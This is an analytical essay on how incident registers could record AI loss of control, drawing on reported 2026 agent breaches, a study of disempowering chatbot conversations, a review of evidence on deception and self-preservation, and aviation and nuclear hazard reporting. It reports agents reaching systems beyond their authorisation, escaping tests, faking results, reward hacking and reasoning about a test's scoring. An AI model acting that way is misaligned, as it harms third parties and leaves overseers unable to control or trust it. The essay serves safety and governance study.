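Models made by Anthropic breached three organisations in 2026. An investigator could contact all three victims, which would be impossible if the victims were a whole society that had lost control of its welfare policy.

According to the title of an AI Incident Database entry, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described this case as separate from the Hugging Face incident.

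One person affected by the UK tests was an open-source maintainer, someone who looks after freely available software. An agent pressured the maintainer. Annotators would know whom to ask about the harm, but because pressure is intangible, one might record an injury where another saw only an annoying exchange.

In the Australian case, the government was a victim for months before it knew about the incident and could report it. In June, an OpenAI agent reportedly gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, during a research task. OpenAI discovered the access in August, and the government received notice in September.

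This is a simple case of Smuha's knowledge gap. Nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent had done until August, so a reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident, like SB 53's 15 days, would not have helped before then. From August, OpenAI knew but the government didn't, and a deadline for telling the victim could have shortened the government's wait. SB 53 would not have shortened it, because its reports go to a Californian agency.

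Whether any Australian patients were victims depends on whether the agent could see information about individuals, which a statistics portal may not contain. If it saw only totals, the injured party is the government, because the agent entered its system without permission.

Famous cases may lead us to overestimate how often loss of control has a victim. Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion because it had been hurt. OpenAI's message board in May hurt almost nobody, and the public learned of it only because of what followed. METR has counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An agent that fakes a result has deceived its user, but if the user never relies on the result, it is hard to say what she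 lost.

### What kind of injury was it?

OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classifies the July case as an AI incident. It lists the affected stakeholder as "Business" and the types of harm as economic or property damage and damage to reputation. The stakeholder and harm entries could stay the same if human criminals had carried out the breach, because Hugging Face would have lost the same data and rebuilt the same machines.

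The incident therefore had a victim and involved a loss of control, but the record lists the break-in as the victim's injury and OpenAI's inability to direct its agents as the cause. If the agents had escaped and spent a week on the internet without breaking into anything, OpenAI would have lost control to a similar extent, but the record would list almost no harm.

A defender of harm schemes could reply that Hugging Face did lose control of something. For part of a weekend, agents had administrator powers over some of its machines, so the company could not be sure that those machines would do what it wanted. Chin and colleagues insist on specifying the level in any claim about control. Here, Hugging Face lost control of some servers but not of the company as a whole, and its staff could still shut the servers down and rebuild them. An intrusion like this becomes the kind of loss that worries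 Kulveit and colleagues only if the victim cannot correct it from a higher level.

Hugging Face also did not want the intruders, but the welfare office wants its AI system, pays for it every year and would be upset if it stopped working. People detect intruders partly because they are trying to keep them out, and nobody at the welfare office is trying to keep the system out.

Hugging Face's recovery is a small example of this welcome kind of dependence. The agents had left more than 17,000 recorded events, which Hugging Face analysed with its own AI agents in hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. It now sensibly advises other companies to have such a model ready. A company that follows this advice will rely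 a little more on AI to recover from incidents caused by AI. No harm scheme would record that change, which is reasonable because so far it has only helped.

### Conversations that people liked

*Who's in Charge?* has evidence about people who willingly hand over their judgement. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. The other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

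In this study, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a resident who wants to save a local forest from developers asks an AI to write her comment to the planning authority. If the comment doesn't express her position, she is disempowered, even though she understands the facts and knows what she cares about.

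Researchers can't see a person's values in a chat log, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale, because random guesses would be within one level between half and three-quarters of the time.

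Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Risk was more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

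Some conversations showed signs that the damage had already happened. In 0.048% of them, about 720 in the sample, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some became convinced that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. In another 0.018%, about 270, people had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me". Some, for example, sent a partner a message that Claude had written and regretted it at once.

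The people who regretted a message know that something went wrong and could report it. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, so a scheme that relied on complaints would tend to miss this larger group.

Users' ratings fit this pattern. They come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, collected between late 2024 and late 2025, in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations where users had acted against their values got a much lower share, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for.

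This is the best evidence so far that people can be worse off after dealing with an AI system and still be pleased with it. But we can't tell from a high rating whether a pleased user was worse off. Someone who copies the AI's draft of a difficult message to her sister word for word and gives it a thumbs-up may have got exactly what she needed. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

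False beliefs are the easiest case to judge, because an outsider can sometimes check, for example, whether the police are really following someone. An outsider has no similar way to check whether a moral judgement is a person's own. In the December sample, the researchers found no one whose value judgements had demonstrably become distorted, but they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation. Someone who had completely absorbed Claude's opinion of her husband would have no reason to mention it, so finding no such cases is very weak evidence about how many there are.

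The study also looks at each conversation separately, so a user who realised three months later that she had made a mistake looks the same in the data as one who never regretted anything. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially around June 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed, or they may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

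High ratings could make the problem worse if companies train models on them. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the answers overall. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but this part of training would not have corrected the problem either.

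None of this measures loss of control over society. The study doesn't count losing a skill as disempowering by itself. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars loses nothing important if she has GPS. Similarly, the caseworkers who forgot how to judge difficult claims would not count as disempowered if their beliefs were accurate and they agreed with every decision they signed.

The planning example suggests how the two might be connected. If thousands of residents let an AI write their comments and few of them check the result, the authority may receive a clear message that few of them intended. *Who's in Charge?* raises a similar possibility about work, where teams of people and AI systems might outcompete people working alone even though what the teams produce fits human values less well. This connection is still a hypothesis, and a week of conversations with one chatbot isn't enough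 to test it.

### How good is the evidence on AI agents?

The incidents of 2026 also bear on whether AI agents could one day escape control for good. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that would make this more likely. These include strategic deception, self-preservation, self-copying to other machines, and reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Three of the paper's authors rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory.

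They conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. They stress that this rating isn't an estimate of probability. Six of the eight properties also got this rating. Self-copying was rated "speculative" because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. Situational awareness, a system's ability to understand and use facts about itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible".

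Under stricter standards, most of the six ratings would drop to "speculative", and only strategic deception would remain "weakly plausible". The reviewers also favoured influential studies, which probably made the evidence look stronger than it is, since striking results attract more attention than null results.

No study gave strong evidence that its results would apply outside the laboratory. In the experiments on self-preservation, for example, researchers put models in artificial crises, such as an imminent shutdown, and often told them what was at stake. A model might resist in these scenarios because resistance seems to fit the story.

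Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so their evidence does not include the Hugging Face incident. They considered the main uncertainty about reward hacking to be whether models would do it under natural conditions. The incident partly addresses this uncertainty, since OpenAI's agents did it during a routine test, on another company's live systems, and nobody had written a scenario to provoke it. The conditions were still unusual, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and the test was about hacking.

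The rating for situational awareness now looks out of date. In July, agents looked up the paper that described the test they were taking and reasoned about how the scoring program worked. They got an important detail wrong, but they knew they were being tested. The incident provides much less evidence about self-preservation and self-copying, since OpenAI says the agents were after test answers.

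The review looks at AI systems that actively evade human control and leaves out passive loss of control. Even if all eight properties had reached the highest rating, that would not show whether a town can still run its own welfare policy. A regulator who relied on the review to set priorities might mistake this omission for a finding that the evidence for passive loss of control is weak.

Uuk and colleagues think experiments may never provide convincing evidence about an AI's most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would risk letting it escape. Incidents are therefore more important as evidence, but Uuk and colleagues also warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them to their source or recover from them. In July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, and tracing it took until 20 July, even though the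 company had good monitoring and the developer was willing to say publicly that its own models were to blame.

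## What can be recorded before there is a victim?

Hugging Face caught the July intrusion with monitoring it had set up before anyone attacked it. Airlines and nuclear plants go further and record dangerous conditions even when nothing goes wrong, because their accidents are rare and terrible.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the ways a system could become dangerous. According to Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), it treats safety as a problem of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break. STPA therefore suits the grid region, where nothing breaks in year 8. Barrett and colleagues adapted this four-step method to systems that contain AI.

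Analysts start by listing the losses to prevent, which for the grid might be deaths, blackouts and a fall in income. They then list the hazards that could lead to these losses. A hazard must be a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment and that people want to prevent.

The last condition lets analysts object to the region's position in year 8 without objecting to delegation to AI. The handbook does not count "aircraft in flight" as a hazard, even though it could end in a crash, because otherwise nobody would build aircraft. Likewise, "an AI system runs the grid" is not a hazard, because the council bought the system for that purpose, but "the region cannot run the grid without the AI system" is a hazard.

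The worst-case condition also lets us record a hazard when no harm follows. A release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard even if the wind blows the gas out to sea. Likewise, the region's position in year 8 is a hazard even in the version of the example where income stays at 110 forever and there is no victim under the counterfactual account.

Analysts turn each hazard into a rule by reversing it. If the hazard is that the region cannot run the grid without the AI system, the rule is that it must always be able to. They can add a second rule for when the first is broken, such as requiring someone to notice the shortage of engineers and start hiring.

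The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. Voters elect the council, the council sets goals and staffing, and the AI system opens and closes switches. The council sees prices, outages and the system's logs. The diagram shows a gap, because the council can't tell from any of this whether its engineers could still do the job themselves.

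In the third step, analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues list four ways. The table shows each one for an order to return the grid to human operation.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The system diverts power away from residents, and the council leaves it in charge |
| Someone takes it when it isn't needed | The council orders a takeover during a harmless fault, and engineers who are out of practice cause a blackout |
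| It comes at the wrong time | The council gives the order in year 12, four years after the region lost the staff to carry it out |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Engineers hand the grid back after an hour, before anyone has found the fault |

The final step is to work out why these things might happen. Barrett and colleagues describe operators who know they should intervene but won't, because they depend on the system. The dependence can be economic or operational, as when factories and hospitals need the cheap power. It can also be political or psychological, as when a mayor has staked her reputation on the handover. In another scenario, people relax a safety rule because nothing has gone wrong for years, although they may just have been lucky. A council that cuts its training budget after six quiet years makes this mistake.

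Drawing on Leveson's earlier work, Barrett and colleagues also note that control often degrades for a long time before some event exposes it. They write that regular audits can reveal this decline, and so can a rule that someone must check how every change to the organisation affects safety. Under such a rule, the council couldn't leave an engineer's post empty without recording how many engineers remained.

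STPA doesn't need a victim, but its handbook says that stakeholders must identify the losses before any analysis begins, and that management, regulators or customers may define them. If the grid operator's managers write the list, it may include fines and lost revenue but not the region's ability to govern its own grid. The woman who was too ill to work may never be asked. Residents who share Gomez's view could add the loss of control itself, but only if someone lets them contribute.

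The method also has gaps. Barrett and colleagues studied a simple arrangement in which people oversee one system that contains AI, and they tested the method on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages. They did not fully address systems with no single controller, or how separate systems affect each other. An STPA of one region's grid could reveal its shortage of engineers but might not reveal that every neighbouring region was letting its engineers go at the same time.

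### Aircraft that come too close

The handbook's first example of a hazard is two aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow. Air traffic controllers call this a loss of separation and have recorded it for decades.

In Germany, aircraft flying on instruments must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 300 metres apart vertically. DFS, the company that runs German air traffic control, says on its page *Infringements of separation* that it automatically records every infringement of these limits and then investigates it, whether a pilot or a controller caused it. The limits include a safety buffer, so an infringement is not necessarily dangerous. Under the definition used by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, an infringement occurs when aircraft do not maintain the prescribed distance, whether or not anyone is injured or frightened.

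This makes a loss of separation easy to record. It has a time, a place and two identifiable aircraft, and a computer can detect it by comparing the distance between them with the required minimum.

The number is a rough guide to danger. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), a discussion paper from the trade association of air traffic control providers, argues that some encounters within the rules are risky and some that break them are fairly safe. Two aircraft six miles apart may be flying straight at each other, while two aircraft four miles apart may be moving away from each other. CANSO suggests also calculating how soon two aircraft would reach their closest point if nobody intervened. This could reveal risks that the current limits miss, but it could also flag thousands of encounters a day, too many to investigate one by one.

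A good record doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then reviewed the airport's earlier data and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 a day, when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 cases, or about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

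The NTSB's chair told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have consulted at any time, according to FlightGlobal. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB criticised the FAA for not analysing the data properly or correcting the problem in time. The NTSB included the failure to review the data in the probable cause of the accident. The hazard was on record for more than three years before there was a victim, and the helicopter route did not change during that time.

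### Nuclear events without a release

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) uses a different criterion. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 so that officials could tell the public how serious an event was. It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The Chernobyl accident was Level 7, and an event that kills one person through radiation is Level 4.

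Raters using the IAEA's user's manual, *INES* (2009), separately score an event's effects on people and the environment, on the barriers that contain radiation inside a plant, and on defence in depth. Defence in depth means having several safety measures, so that if one fails, others still prevent an accident. The event's final rating is the highest of the three scores.

The defence-in-depth criterion covers events in which safety measures failed but nothing else happened. Most nuclear safety events are of this kind, and according to the manual, they would all be rated zero without the criterion. For research reactors and several other types of facility, raters consider how bad an accident would be if every safety measure failed, then count the independent layers of protection that remain. Suppose an inspector finds that two of a research reactor's four layers were out of order for a month.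 Nobody received any radiation, but the event still gets a rating, based on the two layers that were left. Raters can add a level if, for example, one cause disabled several layers at once, or the event revealed a poor safety culture.

An event that only weakened defence in depth can't be rated above Level 3, because it made an accident more likely but didn't cause one. A near-disaster therefore always ranks below a single death from radiation. This rule is reasonable if the plant can repair its safety systems the following week, but it would be a poor one for the grid region, where the engineers are one layer of protection and would also have to repair the others.

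Countries take part in INES voluntarily and set their own rules about what plants must report. INES is not a formal reporting system, but the IAEA asks countries to share events of Level 2 and above, within 24 hours if possible.

### No safe distance and no fixed barriers

For AI agents, a natural substitute for five nautical miles is the boundary of what they are authorised to access. OpenAI's agents crossed such a boundary when they reached the internet without permission on 26 May 2026. A register like the German one would have recorded this automatically, and someone would have had to investigate it.

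A nuclear-style count of barriers would have looked even worse. OpenAI had at least three: it kept the agents apart, kept them offline, and had staff who could stop a test. All three had failed by the end of June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

But a reactor's barriers stay much the same from year to year, and engineers know roughly how much radioactive material is behind them. The barriers around an AI model vary from test to test, and a barrier that holds one model may not hold its successor. It is also hard to tell which barriers are independent. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, a single flaw could disable both.

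A slow handover of decisions crosses no boundary, because someone has authorised every step. But planners can still calculate a safe margin for a single service. Suppose a region needs 12 engineers to run its grid without AI. It has 27 in year 0, and two retire every year, so it drops below 12 in year 8. Training replacements takes three years, during which another six engineers will retire. If the council also needs a year to find the money, two more will leave before training starts. The region should therefore keep at least 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 engineers. It falls below this limit in year 4, when it has 19.

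The entry for year 4 would resemble a loss of separation between aircraft. The residents are richer than they would have been without the handover, and the grid has more than enough staff to run it that day, but the safety margin is gone.

Such a limit is much harder to set for a whole society. A grid operator can learn from experience how many engineers it needs, but no country knows how many of its officials must be able to judge a difficult case without AI. Still, the limits for aircraft are useful because they are easy to check and everyone accepts them, even though they don't measure risk exactly. A rough limit for AI might likewise be worth having long before anyone can justify a precise one.

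### Three ways to repair the record

There are at least three ways to make loss of control easier to record. They differ in what triggers an entry, who reports it, and whether the entry can be made before the last correction date.

| Repair | What triggers an entry | Who reports it | Before the last correction date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add control to the interests that a harm scheme protects | Someone loses control of something important, or is likely to | Journalists, annotators and the people affected | If the scheme accepts likely losses, or if people can still win control back |
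| Keep a register of hazards and near misses | A barrier fails or someone crosses a limit | Developers, operators, their staff and outside monitors | Often for AI agents, but for slow handovers only if someone has set a limit |
| Measure control regularly | A measure falls below a set level | Operators, with independent auditors | Yes, if the level leaves enough time to act |

The easiest fix is to add loss of control to the list of harms. The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues already has a category for lost autonomy, which other schemes could copy. California could similarly remove the requirement of death or injury from the part of SB 53 that covers loss of control. Residents who had lost control but no money could then have a recognised complaint, and annotators would have a reason to look for such losses.

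But an entry made only after control is lost may come too late, as it would in the grid region unless a neighbour could lend engineers. To avoid this, annotators would have to record a likely loss in advance, with some evidence that it was coming. They would also need to say how important the loss must be, or they would have to include every chatbot that gives an unauthorised discount.

A separate register would give annotators some of that evidence. It would record unauthorised access, disabled monitoring, ignored alarms and staffing below an agreed limit, whether or not anyone had been harmed. SB 53's clause on deceptive models is a narrow version of this idea. The register should include simple systems as well as the most advanced ones, because Hoffmann found that harm has so far had little to do with a model's capabilities.

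The register would depend on people who may not want to report. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes the Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Assessments of the refinery's culture agreed that staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems to their superiors. A caseworker who reported that she had stopped reading files would be admitting her own lapse, so she would need protection from punishment.

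Outsiders could fill some of the gap. Bollinger and colleagues concluded that it is partly feasible for investigators to detect loss of control from publicly available information. They don't expect such methods alone to work in real time or with high confidence. They had no confirmed incident to test the methods on when they published in June 2026, less than three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. They recommend an international monitoring body that is independent of the leading AI developers.

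Their approach could even help with slow handovers. Bollinger and colleagues think monitors should focus first on AI systems that an institution installed legitimately but that drift beyond what it intended, and they suggest checking budgets and procurement records for signs of drift. In the welfare office, a journalist might notice that spending on the AI system had doubled while the budget for training caseworkers had fallen to zero.

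**Regular measures** can be taken even when nothing has happened. Boudreaux suggests one, the override rate, but it is hard to interpret once a system makes few mistakes. In year 5, a caseworker in the welfare office who reads every file carefully would override the system about three times in 1,000 claims, while one who signs everything would never override it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

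A better test is to plant mistakes. Airports test luggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to some X-ray pictures. If the welfare office slipped 20 wrong suggestions into a year's claims, a careful caseworker would catch most of them and a careless one would catch hardly any. Before paying the claimants, the office would have to correct any planted mistakes that nobody caught.

Another measure is whether an organisation can still work without AI. A simple annual test would reveal the grid region's problem too late, because the staff would still pass in year 7, with 13 engineers, and first fail in year 8, with 11. The test has to be harder than the real task. If the region sent eight of its engineers home and asked the rest to run the grid, those left would fail in year 4, when there would be 11 of them out of a staff of 19.

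RAND's metrics of who has the final say in a decision could be added to these, if an auditor could establish who actually decides. An impact assessment, like those in environmental law, could set the limits before an organisation bought the system, while it still had experts who knew how many people the work needed.

### Acting on a warning

Someone must also be ready to act on an entry. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for catastrophic cases, using the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan to contain the system and remove the threat. If it would be impossible, they can only prepare in advance, by changing infrastructure and institutions so that people keep a way to regain it.

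Gruetzemacher separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones, which include a society gradually becoming dependent on AI. Gruetzemacher recommends measures that become more drastic as the danger grows for adversarial cases, and circuit breakers for accidental ones. Circuit breakers are automatic interventions like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes.

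A circuit breaker works if stopping the system is enough to end the danger. It would help with trading programs that react to each other too fast for people to follow. It would not help the grid region after year 8, because switching off the AI system would cut the region's power. The plan also leaves out how to detect an incident and verify it, so it depends on someone else noticing in time.

### False alarms, gaming and self-made rules

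Recording hazards produces far more entries than recording injuries, and most of those hazards will not lead to an injury. Staff at an airport with 13 close encounters a day may start to treat them as normal. Ranking entries by severity helps, but an office that handles thousands of reports can still miss the important one. Acting on a false alarm also costs money. If the neighbouring region would have lent its engineers anyway, the council that started hiring in year 4 has paid for training it didn't need.

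The number of entries can also mislead. Switzerland's civil aviation office, FOCA, recorded more infringements of separation in 2024 than in 2023. It attributed the increase to more reports from the control tower and approach controllers at Zurich, and partly to a new category for aircraft that fly too close behind a larger one. Similarly, an AI company that reports twice as many near misses as its rival may be more dangerous, or it may report them more honestly. If a regulator punishes companies for high numbers, they will report fewer of their near misses.

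People can also game the measures. If a regulator required caseworkers to override 5% of the AI system's suggestions, they would have to reject correct ones to reach the target, and some claimants would lose money they were owed. A grid operator could keep retired engineers on its staff list to stay above 20. Surprise tests are harder to game than staff lists and targets, but more expensive.

Letting developers define their own hazards is a more serious problem. Management may choose which losses to consider at the start of an STPA, and a company that doesn't want to count unauthorised internet access can call it expected behaviour during a test. In aviation, companies don't decide which events to report, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the occurrences that they and their staff must report. A similar list for AI could start with the boundaries that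 agents crossed in 2026. Regulators would have to update it often and would need advice from developers, who know the most about their models but also have the most to gain from a short list.

### People who are already hurt

Another objection is that attention to possible victims takes attention away from real ones. Annotators who spend an hour on a welfare office that makes decent decisions can't use that hour to study the case of a man jailed overnight because of a bad match. Companies may also be more comfortable discussing what their systems might do in ten years than what those systems did last month.

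The usual reply is that one register can hold both hazards and injuries. INES covers both failed safety systems and radiation injuries, and CSET's framework covers both harm issues and harm events. Hazards and injuries also often have the same cause. In the ETS case, a rule requiring an investigation whenever software flagged more than, say, a quarter of test-takers could have protected people who later lost their visas. The people most at risk from a badly supervised system are often similar to those it has already hurt.

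This reply doesn't add annotators, so someone still has to decide which cases come first. INES ranks deaths above every event without consequences, which protects existing victims but would leave the grid region far down the list until it was too late. A register for AI could rate each entry on the harm already done, where the man in the cell would rank high, and separately on how much time is left to prevent more, where the region in year 4 would rank high.
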